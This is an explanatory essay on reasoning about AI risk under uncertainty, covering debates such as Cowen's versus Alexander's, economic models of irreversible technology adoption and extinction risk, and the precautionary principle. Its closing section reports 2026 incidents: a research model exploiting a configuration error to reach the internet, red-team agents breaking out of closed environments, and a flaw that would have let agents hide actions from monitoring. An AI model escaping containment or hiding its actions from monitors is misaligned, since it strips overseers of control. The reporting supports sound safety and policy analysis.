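Cowen doesn't claim that AI will be harmless. He connects printing with Europe's religious wars and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but says he would still choose to have printing "in a heartbeat". He also supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

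Cowen's claims about standing still and about rivals are predictions, and they don't depend on ignorance of what AI will do. Someone who knew exactly what it would do might still think that China would build it anyway. Cowen expects America's long period of calm to end soon, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation on AI. He also expects the good effects of the coming changes to considerably outweigh the bad. He allows that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly. That may include what rival governments will do in the next few years, but not the long-run balance of good and bad, which he says nobody can foresee.

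Cowen answers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land by saying that we will face radical uncertainty whatever we do, even if we stand still. But people who have to travel can still choose the safer plane. As Cowen says, a world that developed AI slowly would have its own dangers, and AI might help with some of them. We can't tell which course is safer, though, if we know nothing about the dangers of either.

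### Is extinction one scenario or many?

Suppose someone writes down 1,000 detailed stories about the next century, covering every possibility, and each has a 0.1% chance of coming true. If humanity dies out in five of them, the chance of extinction is 0.5%, but if it dies out in 300, the chance is 30%. We can't tell how many of the stories end badly from the fact that each one is unlikely.

Cowen calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future". But extinction, like survival, is a category that includes many possible futures. Nobody would call survival a distant possibility just because each particular way of surviving is unlikely.

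The online essay *simple argument that ai poses danger* gives a reason to worry about AI that doesn't depend on any particular scenario. It argues that AI will probably change life faster than anything has since our species began, and that people find rapid change hard to steer, especially when powerful groups want different things. The world could therefore turn out very badly for people, even if nobody can say how. The argument shows that such an outcome is possible but gives no reason to think it likely.

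Cowen's claim that people find destruction too easy to imagine is stronger. Someone in 1450 could have guessed that printing would spread heresy and start fights, but would have found it much harder to imagine scientific journals or copyright law. Cowen appeals to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that societies adapt through the separate decisions of many people, which no single person could plan or describe in advance. If that is right, our failure to imagine how people would cope with AI is poor evidence that they won't. This is a fair warning to anyone who has become more pessimistic mainly by imagining more ways AI could kill people.

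However, Cowen's explanation for this bias, that "it is easier to destroy than create", is also a claim about the world. There are far more ways to break an engine than to improve it, so a random change will probably make it worse. If nobody steers how AI changes the world, the same fact is a reason to expect damage.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Cowen within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as reasoning that because we have no idea how a situation will go, it will be fine. In his example, astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, and nobody is reassured by not knowing what will happen.

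Alexander had trouble working out the strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considers three candidates. One is that things very rarely kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should assume AI won't either. Alexander replies that we have no *base rate*, or past frequency, for alien starships, because none has ever come, and that we also have no base rate for AI more capable than people.

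Cowen may instead mean that if there are 100 possible outcomes and extinction is one of them, its chance is 1%. Alexander points out that the aliens might be missionaries, want to buy uranium, or have died long ago. If each story counted equally, we could make the chance of an attack as small as we liked by inventing more of them. The stories also differ greatly in how many possibilities they cover. "The aliens want to study us" includes a great many, while hardly any fit Alexander's story of a religion that requires the aliens to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years.

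The remaining candidate is to treat the chance of something as zero until somebody proves it can happen. Alexander recalls doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't, either.

These are good replies, but Alexander isn't quite fair to Cowen. He quotes the claim that extinction is a distant possibility and the conclusion that we should take the plunge, but leaves out the paragraphs in between, where Cowen argues that standing still is impossible and that rivals will proceed. Without those paragraphs, Cowen's conclusion appears to rest on ignorance alone.

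The starship is also frightening because we would know that anyone who can send a ship that size between the stars has much better technology than we do. By contrast, people build AI themselves and can test it before they give it any power, though the tests may miss something. The example therefore shows that ignorance isn't reassuring, but not that AI is as alarming as the starship.

Alexander's own rule for ignorance has a problem too. He says that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. Suppose you know nothing about the colour of a hidden ball. By this rule, it has a 50% chance of being red, a 50% chance of being blue and a 50% chance of being green, which add up to an impossible 150%. You could instead treat the three colours as equally likely,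 but then the probabilities would change whenever you thought of another colour.

Alexander's objection to counting stories about aliens also applies to AI. If we treat every possibility as equally likely, the probability of extinction depends on how we divide up the possibilities. It is 50% if the possibilities are that humanity dies out or survives, but 33% if we split survival into losing control and staying in charge.

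Alexander says he reached his own estimate, a 33% chance of extinction from AI, by thinking about the question a lot, so the problem with his rule doesn't refute it. The problem does mean that ignorance is no better a reason for saying 50% than for saying 1%. Alexander rightly complains that Cowen never says what probability "distant" stands for, but anyone who gives a number, including 50%, needs reasons for it.

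Cowen's later statements rely less on ignorance. In a May 2023 episode of the podcast EconTalk, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to avoid a risk that is far from certain. In a later interview, quoted in the Stanford blog post *Tyler Cowen*, he said he had never been convinced that AI would "rise up and destroy the world".

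This is a more reasonable position, but it doesn't fit well with radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee such things, no case could be convincing, so it makes little sense to ask for a better one. By asking for one, Cowen accepts that evidence could change the probability. He can object to the loss of freedom without knowing how dangerous AI is, but he would need to know this to judge whether the loss was worth it.

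Cowen still expects AI to be important. The title of his latest monograph refers to a "pending AI revolution". According to the blog post *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), he argues in the final chapter that "marginalism", the approach to economics that gave his blog its name, will dwindle.

### What if the model is wrong?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* that the two camps often misunderstand each other's probabilities. Some people report the probability that their own picture of the future implies, while others first adjust for the chance that the picture is missing something, which Ngo calls Knightian uncertainty. For example, someone who can't imagine any way for humans and aliens to cooperate might still give cooperation a 20% chance, because there may be ways they haven't thought of.

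Ngo thinks this adjustment is reasonable. Someone 200 years ago trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 would probably have considered the sciences they knew or could imagine, which wouldn't have included computer science. But to a listener who makes such adjustments, "a 90% chance of catastrophe" sounds like a claim to predict the future with impossible accuracy. The pessimist and the listener then discuss whether anyone can know such things, and never get to the reasons for the 90%. Ngo advises pessimists to say instead that they see very few ways for humanity to survive, so that listeners can make their own adjustment.

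One commenter on Ngo's post doubts that Cowen merely misunderstood. On this reading, Cowen thinks our civilisation has done well by letting people act on their own judgement when nobody knows what will happen, and that we should keep doing so. This is a much better argument than the one Alexander attacks, because it is based on past results. However, most of those results come from cases where people survived their mistakes and could correct them.

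Doubting a model doesn't tell us which way to adjust it. Suppose your model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, and you think there is a 50% chance that the model is any good. Your overall estimate depends on what you expect if it isn't:

| Chance of catastrophe if the model is no good | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |

Ngo says that people who think the other side has the burden of proof often add whatever probability the arguments leave unexplained to the probability that the claim is false, which he calls unprincipled. Another commenter says that doubt about a pessimistic model is reassuring only if you have a separate reason to expect things to go well when the model fails. Optimists should also allow for the chance that their own models are wrong. In the earlier example of particle accelerators, a small chance of a mistake in the calculation made the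 overall risk a thousand times larger.

Ignorance can also be dangerous in itself. One of Ngo's commenters is more pessimistic because it is hard to predict when AI systems will acquire important abilities, such as awareness of their own situation. Engineers will find it harder to make a system safe if they can't tell what it will be able to do. But another commenter points out that a good pinball player can keep the ball in play for a long time, even though nobody can predict where it will be after more than a few bounces. People can control something without being able to predict it far ahead, as long as they can see what it is doing and act quickly enough. Much of the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics is about whether people will be able to do this with AI.

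Ignorance may also explain why AI ranks so high among the dangers people worry about. Ben Garfinkel noticed, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Suppose researchers hear of 20 possible dangers and reasonably give each a 10% chance of being real. They investigate ten, and on average nine turn out to be harmless. Nobody can investigate the other ten, so those stay at 10% and make up most of the remaining list, even though they were never more likely to be real than the first ten.

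This is a good reason not to treat AI's place at the top of such a list as evidence that it is especially dangerous, but it doesn't justify lowering the estimate of the risk. If a full investigation has a 90% chance of showing that a suspected danger is harmless and a 10% chance of showing that it is real, the probability that it is real is 10% before anyone investigates.

### What does the record of inventions show?

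Humanity has survived a great many inventions. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for turning such a record into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). The rule assumes that the chance is the same in every trial and that, before the first trial, every possible value of that chance seemed equally likely. If none of 100 major inventions has caused human extinction, the chance that the next one will is 1/102, or about 1%.

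The true rate could be somewhat higher. If each invention had a 3% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of surviving all 100 (0.97^100), so by the usual statistical standard, the record rules out rates much above 3%. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone would be a very large risk for a single invention.

Both figures depend on AI being one more major invention. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives 1/2, the same 50% Alexander starts from. It has a similar problem, because the answer depends on which cases we count and how. In the table below, the 100 inventions and the dozen species are Alexander's round numbers, and the other counts are made up to show how much the choice matters.

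| Reference class | Past cases | Extinctions | Laplace's estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable inventions, large and small | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Major inventions since agriculture | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Inventions as important as electricity | 25 | 0 | 4% |
| Inventions that might have killed everyone | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 93% |

Most inventions could never have killed everyone, so their safety record is weak evidence about those that could. The bicycle's excellent record, for example, is almost no evidence about whether an engineered virus would be safe. If we count only the inventions that might have killed everyone, such as nuclear weapons, we have very few cases, and we don't yet know how they will turn out.

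Alexander argues that anyone can find a base rate to suit their argument. As an alternative to the record of inventions, he offers the record of successor species. About a dozen times, he says, one species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. This history is doubtful, since some of the earlier species may have disappeared by gradually evolving into later ones, and modern humans interbred with Neanderthals. Our ancestors also didn't design their successors or get to test them first. But Alexander doesn't claim that this is the right comparison. Members of the online forum LessWrong call this kind of argument over base rates "reference class tennis", and he agrees with them that "the only winning move is not to play".

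It is hard to avoid choosing a reference class, because any estimate has to draw on past experience of some kind. We can at least ask, as Mary Hesse did about analogies, whether the features AI shares with the earlier cases are the ones that caused the outcome. Humanity has survived its inventions mainly because they lacked the power to destroy it or because people kept them under control. Where more intelligent species did drive others out, they presumably did so by pursuing their own interests in competition with them. To know which class AI belongs to, we would have to know whether people will keep control of it and whether it will pursue goals of its own, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the base rate.

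Even a small doubt about which class AI belongs to makes a large difference to the estimated risk. Suppose you think there is a 95% chance that AI belongs with the major inventions and a 5% chance that it belongs with the successor species. The overall risk is then about 5.6% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 93%), and more than four fifths of it comes from the less likely class.

### Could anyone have seen a worse record?

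Anyone who looks back at history will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous its past was, because if a major invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate natural dangers such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions.

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a giant eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a certain period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, the volcano would erupt on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. People on these planets would therefore see eruptions 5.5 times less often than they really happen. If a disaster always kills everyone, no one alive will ever find one in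 their planet's past. They conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates of how likely such disasters are when those estimates are based on history.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom looked for a way around this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which considers events that could destroy whole regions of space. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could stop them from forming. The Earth formed fairly late, so such events are probably rare. Tegmark and Bostrom estimated a rate of less than one in a billion years.

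In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that survivors with a long enough record can estimate the risk of eruptions from their past frequency, without correcting for their own survival. He agrees that survivors see fewer eruptions than happen on average across all the planets. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

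We can apply his argument to inventions. Suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses, that each major invention had a 5% chance of killing everyone and that none had any chance of doing so. Under the first, humanity had only about a 0.6% chance of surviving 100 inventions (0.95^100). Since humanity did survive them, the probability of the first hypothesis falls from 50% to about 0.6%. This holds even though nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative.

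Thomas defends this last step by imagining a Martian who would have been alive whatever happened on Earth. She could have found a dead planet, but she finds a living one and reasonably concludes that fatal eruptions there are rare. A person on Earth can know the same facts about its history. He differs from her only in being the Earthling, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should reach the same conclusion.

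In other cases, selection can make a record worthless as evidence. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence that the diet is healthy, because he chose them for being old. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, that would be good evidence. Thomas says humanity's position isn't exactly like either case, but he concludes that our survival counts as evidence.

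Thomas seems right to count survival as evidence, though the matter isn't settled. It depends on how people should reason about the fact that they exist, and he expects others to dispute his answer. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also argues against correcting for the effect, but expresses extreme uncertainty.

The dispute over this bias matters less for AI than for asteroids. Ćirković and colleagues focus on natural dangers, and say that people can rarely learn much about man-made ones from the distant past. If they are right about the bias, the record of inventions is less reassuring than it looks, but it gives us no reason to expect extinction. If Thomas is right, we can accept the record as it stands, but we still have to decide whether AI is enough like earlier inventions for the record to apply.

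The bias also nearly disappears for disasters that people usually survive. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving the eruption in the example, people would underestimate its frequency by only about 5%. So if inventions had often killed half of humanity, we would expect to know about it, and none has. This is good evidence that inventions like those of the past rarely come close to causing extinction. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control might not cause smaller disasters first.

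## When is ignorance of the outcome a reason for caution?

Someone who expects a new technology to do more good than harm can still have a good reason to delay it. Waiting has value when people can't undo a decision and may learn something important before they have to make it. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. For example, a developer who leaves a wilderness alone can still build there later, but can't restore it after building. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed this effect for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

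### What is waiting worth?

Suppose a technology can be used for two periods. There is an 80% chance that it is good and worth 10 units a period, and a 20% chance that it is bad and does 30 units of damage a period. On average, it is worth 2 units a period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). Suppose also that laboratory tests will show which kind it is by the end of the first period, whether or not anyone has used it.

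If people can withdraw the technology, they should deploy it at once. They gain an average of 2 in the first period and 8 (0.8 × 10) in the second, when they keep it only if it is good, for a total of 10. If they wait for the test results, they gain an average of only 8, because they miss the first period.

If people can't withdraw the technology, deploying it at once is worth 2 in each period, or 4 in total. Waiting is still worth 8, because people who wait will deploy it only if it turns out to be good. So they should wait, even though the technology and the odds are the same as before.

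The answer changes again if laboratory tests reveal nothing and people can learn only by using the technology. Waiting for one period would then teach them nothing, and deploying the technology for the remaining period would be worth 2. Deploying it at once would still be worth 4, but a trial at one-tenth of full scale would be worth 7.6. The trial brings 0.2 in the first period. In the second, people either expand a good technology to full scale or remain stuck with a tenth of a bad one. On average, the first possibility adds 8 and the second subtracts 0.6 (0.2 × 3).

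| Can people withdraw it? | How do they learn? | Deploy fully now | Wait one period | Try it at one-tenth scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | By testing, without use | 10 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Yes | Only by use | 10 | 2 | 8.2 |
| No | By testing, without use | 4 | 8 | 7.6 |
| No | Only by use | 4 | 2 | 7.6 |

The trial does well only because a bad technology does little harm at small scale. If it did its full 30 units of damage per period even at one-tenth scale, the trial would be worth −3.2, which is worse than never using the technology.

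People disagree about whether harm from AI would shrink in this way. A faulty diagnostic program tried at one hospital can harm only that hospital's patients. But people who fear that an AI system could escape and take control think a single copy might be enough to do so. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports each view, because the harm spread beyond the test but was small enough to repair.

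Arrow and Fisher called the value of being able to learn before committing *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as the value of waiting if you will learn something minus its value if you won't. When testing is informative and nobody can withdraw the technology, it is 8 − 2 = 6. Quasi-option value is never negative, so ignoring the chance to learn can only bias a decision towards going ahead. But waiting isn't always better. If the bad technology did less than 20 units of damage a period, it would be better to deploy it at once, even though nobody could withdraw it.

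The example also takes the probabilities as known, so strictly it is about risk and not ignorance. But the decision doesn't require an exact figure, because with 30 units of damage, waiting is better whenever the chance that the technology is bad is above one in seven. Somebody who was sure that the chance was between 20% and 60% would know to wait, but the example doesn't settle what to do when one has no idea whether the chance is above or below one in seven.

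In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD says that quasi-option value, the value of delaying a decision to learn more, requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. Not knowing the outcome meets only the first condition. Delay can also be irreversible, because a patient who dies while a drug is held back can't benefit from its later approval.

### How fast should AI spread?

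Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to AI. They imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their main example, the new technology has a 20% chance of causing a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched by then can't switch back, and each of these suffers damage worth between one and five times its output.

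The probability of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40, so it makes sense to let the technology spread gradually, starting where it could do the least damage. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the new technology reaches every sector in about 40 years under the best plan. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60.

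Acemoglu and Lensman's surprising result, that a better technology should spread more slowly, has two causes. First, they assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, as when AI that writes better also produces better disinformation. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

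The 40 and 60 years are better read as an illustration of the irreversibility effect than as a timetable, because they depend heavily on the starting point. In the example, the two technologies are equally good at first, so delay initially loses no benefits. Solving Acemoglu and Lensman's equation with their numbers shows that no sector should switch for about the first 18 years in the slower case, or 9 in the faster one. But AI is already useful, so delaying it loses benefits from the first day.

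Their argument about companies depends less on the numbers. Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too quickly. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the uses most dangerous to everyone else can be the most profitable. A uniform tax on AI would slow all firms but wouldn't change that order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve matters by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until people know more, while letting the others choose freely. But officials would need some idea in advance of which sectors are the most dangerous.

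Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that people learn about AI's harms as time passes, however little they use it. He calls this "lab learning". In his own model, people discover harms only by using AI, and wider use makes discovery more likely. For instance, using AI at half its full scale gives a 50% chance of discovering that it is harmful.

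If people can withdraw the technology, learning by use is a reason to deploy it sooner. With the earlier example's payoffs, full deployment brings an average loss in the first period if the chance that the technology is bad is above 25%. But it remains worthwhile up to 40%, because what people learn in the first period protects them in the second.

If people can't withdraw the technology, and the chance that it is bad is still the original 20%, the best choice under Gans's assumptions is to deploy it at two thirds of full scale, which is worth about 4.7. The one-tenth trial is now worth only 2.7, because it has a 10% chance of exposing a bad technology. A small trial therefore has to be informative as well as safe.

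Gans also finds that learning by use can make a pessimist more willing to adopt a technology. If the technology has a 27% chance of being bad, it loses 0.8 a period on average, so people who expected to learn nothing from using it would not adopt it. But starting at a little under half scale is worth about 0.8 over the two periods, because people will probably either discover the harm or become confident enough to expand.

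Whether people have to use a technology to learn about a harm depends on the harm. Fisher and Hanemann note that an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Similarly, testers can check whether an AI model would help someone make a weapon before its developer releases it. They can't find out in a laboratory whether students with AI tutors will learn more or stop trying, because that depends on how millions of people react. Gans is mainly concerned with harms like this, such as lost jobs and misinformation.

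Gans's practical advice is more cautious than "accelerate" suggests. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage. In another working paper, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Such payments can't work for the worst harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue it after an extinction.

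### How much risk of extinction is growth worth?

Acemoglu and Lensman measure disasters in lost output, while the economist Charles Jones considers extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that each year of using AI would raise people's consumption by 10% but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. Estimates of what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death suggest that they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk is therefore about as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. A 2% risk is about as bad as losing 12%, which is more than they gain, so they should stop using AI at once.

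As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another dollar, so eventually even a 1% yearly risk of extinction is too much. How soon this happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls. If every doubling of consumption is equally welcome, which economists call *log utility*, people should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If they are somewhat more averse to risk, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have run a 4% chance of extinction.

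In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction they should accept. A coefficient of about 1 corresponds to log utility, and a higher one means extra money loses its value faster.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and life expectancy doubles to 200 years |
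|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth makes little difference in the lower two rows, because someone who is already rich gains little from more money. Longer life makes a large difference because extra years don't lose their value in the same way. A person who might live for another 100 years thanks to AI is weighing the risk of losing their life against the chance of extending it.

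Jones says that the 1% and 2% risks are "completely made up", so we can't use the model to decide whether to proceed. But it does show that two people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about what to do, because one of them may value getting richer more or expect AI to cure more diseases.

The high figures in the last column need some care because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Suppose the risk-aversion coefficient is 2, AI would double life expectancy, and the chance of extinction is 20%. According to the table, people should accept that risk. But Jones's equations also show that waiting ten years while researchers made AI safer would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below about 17%. Jones mentions delay but leaves it out of the model.

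He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents all future generations from existing. People who hold this view should accept lower risks than those in the table.

Scott Alexander, who accused Tyler Cowen of the safe uncertainty fallacy, has made a simpler argument from gambling. He thinks that technology has been an excellent bet, and that people were wrong to block nuclear power. But even an excellent bet stops being good when the gambler stakes everything. Suppose a bet doubles your stake 75% of the time and otherwise loses it. If you bet all your money ten times in a row, you have only a 5.6% chance of having any left (0.75^10). If you bet half of your money each time, the most likely result is eight wins and two losses, which leaves you with 6.4 times what you started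 with. Most technologies risk only part of what humanity has, but Alexander argues that AI might risk all of it.

The gambling rule Alexander has in mind, the *Kelly criterion*, is usually justified by log utility. Jones also uses log utility, yet in his model people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. This is because Jones counts death as a very large but finite loss, whereas for the gambler, having no money at all is infinitely bad, so no prize can justify risking it. Alexander's rule therefore depends on how bad one thinks extinction would be, not on the mathematics alone.

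One can also object that AI development is a long series of small bets, and that developers can stop if the early ones go badly. This is a good answer when each step puts only a little at stake, but not when a step could lead to an irreversible loss of control.

### What does the precautionary principle add?

Lawyers and governments usually discuss these questions in terms of the *precautionary principle*. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of the principle require anyone who wants to introduce a new technology to show first that it is safe.

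The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects, most fully in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including delay. A hospital that adopts an AI program for reading scans may lose patients to the program's mistakes. If it waits for proof of safety, it may lose patients whose tumours the program would have found. Both choices risk serious harm, so a rule against risking serious harm forbids both. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks, usually the familiar ones.

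This objection seems right about a rule that covers every serious harm. It is weaker against a rule that covers only the very worst outcomes, because the options may then differ a great deal. Sunstein himself has defended special precautions against catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as *maximin*.

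Maximin is far too cautious for everyday decisions, since anyone who followed it would never cross a road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argues that it makes sense only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the worst outcomes of the other options are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option. He adds that the feared outcome must be realistic, because otherwise any imagined disaster could justify a ban.

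AI may meet some of these conditions, but probably not the condition that people care little about the gains. Jones's results show that it would be easy to give up AI for the sake of safety if it only made rich people richer, but much harder if it could double the human lifespan. Maximin also requires a safe option, and Cowen denies that there is one, because he expects a turbulent world with or without AI.

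The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different argument against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover what is safe by trying things, and that a rule forbidding any trial without a prior guarantee against error would prevent them from finding out. Vaccines, for example, harm a few people but protect many more. He also thought that slowing economic growth to avoid one danger leaves people more vulnerable to others, because richer societies can afford better hospitals and stronger buildings.

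Wildavsky thought planning for a particular danger worked well when people could predict it and knew what to do about it, as with a river that floods every spring. Otherwise, he argued, they do better to build up general resources for coping with whatever happens. He treated ignorance as a reason to spend less on prevention, which is almost the opposite of the precautionary principle.

Wildavsky's argument depends on errors being small and noticeable enough for people to correct. That was true of most earlier technologies, though the correction could take decades, as it did with leaded petrol. In the worked example, his argument fits the technology that people can withdraw, or the small trial that does little harm. It is much less useful when people may be unable to recover from the first error.

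### Should governments restrict AI or prepare for it?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience much as Wildavsky did. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to Derek Thompson's suggestion that AI's dangers may justify "extraordinary" action by governments. Thompson didn't define the word, so they offer three tests. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, if the burden falls on someone other than the wrongdoer, or if it bypasses the normal legislative process, for example through an emergency order. The more of these tests a measure meets, the stronger they say the case for it has to be, though they don't rule such measures out.

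Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting access to powerful AI would do badly on these tests and would gain only a few months, until freely available models caught up. For a longer delay, a government would have to control which models people could publish, and perhaps which researchers could move abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan ask those who want restrictions to say where they would stop. They also expect the same problem to return with later digital technologies, so an emergency measure would become a permanent power over what people may build and publish.

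They would rather make attacks harder to carry out. A terrorist might learn from an AI model how to make a virus, but would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether the terrorist learned from an AI model or a textbook.

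They also admit why governments have done so little of this. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, all of which they think the American government is bad at providing, while a restriction on a few companies may need only a presidential order. This weakens their case somewhat, because a government that can't organise resilience won't be protected by it. They reply that if a country relies on restriction alone, a single discovery that makes models cheaper to train could bring all the danger at once, when nobody is ready for it.

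Resilience also depends on people being able to recover from the first failure, and they might not recover from an AI takeover. Resilience measures such as DNA screening and better software security would help prevent some disasters. But the essay is about people who misuse AI, and its proposals would do less against a system that its developers had lost control of.

In the worked example, deploying at once becomes better than waiting when the damage falls below 20 units a period. So Kapoor and Narayanan have a strong argument against delay, but it applies only to dangers that preparation can reduce, such as cyberattacks.

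The two policies are compatible, and a short restriction can be useful because it gives defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for tests of new models before release, which they consider only mildly extraordinary. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should approach AI, describes their problem as a choice between acting too early, on poor information, and acting too late to have much influence. It argues that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. This applies the irreversibility effect to government itself, because officials who know how to inspect an AI company don't have to use that knowledge, but they can't acquire it quickly in a crisis.

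### What did the pauses of 2026 achieve?

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on. In 2026 some of them paused parts of their work for shorter periods, mostly after something had gone wrong. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

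OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI has now blocked these models from accessing the internet during training.

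During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed environments. Some found previously unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company says it repaired these weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

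This was a good use of a pause, and it doesn't fit neatly into either kind of learning. OpenAI didn't have to sell the models to learn about the danger, but it had to run capable agents and let them attack its defences. It would have learned very little if it had only waited for 11 days.

The pause also made systems outside the company a little more secure. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but have only now released a new version with the correction.

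These pauses were hardly extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's tests. The companies restricted themselves, mostly in response to things their own systems had done, and no government used emergency powers. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about the kind of restriction Kapoor and Narayanan oppose. They are also weak evidence that a long pause would work, because a company loses little to its rivals in 11 days but could lose a lot in six months.

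OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes.
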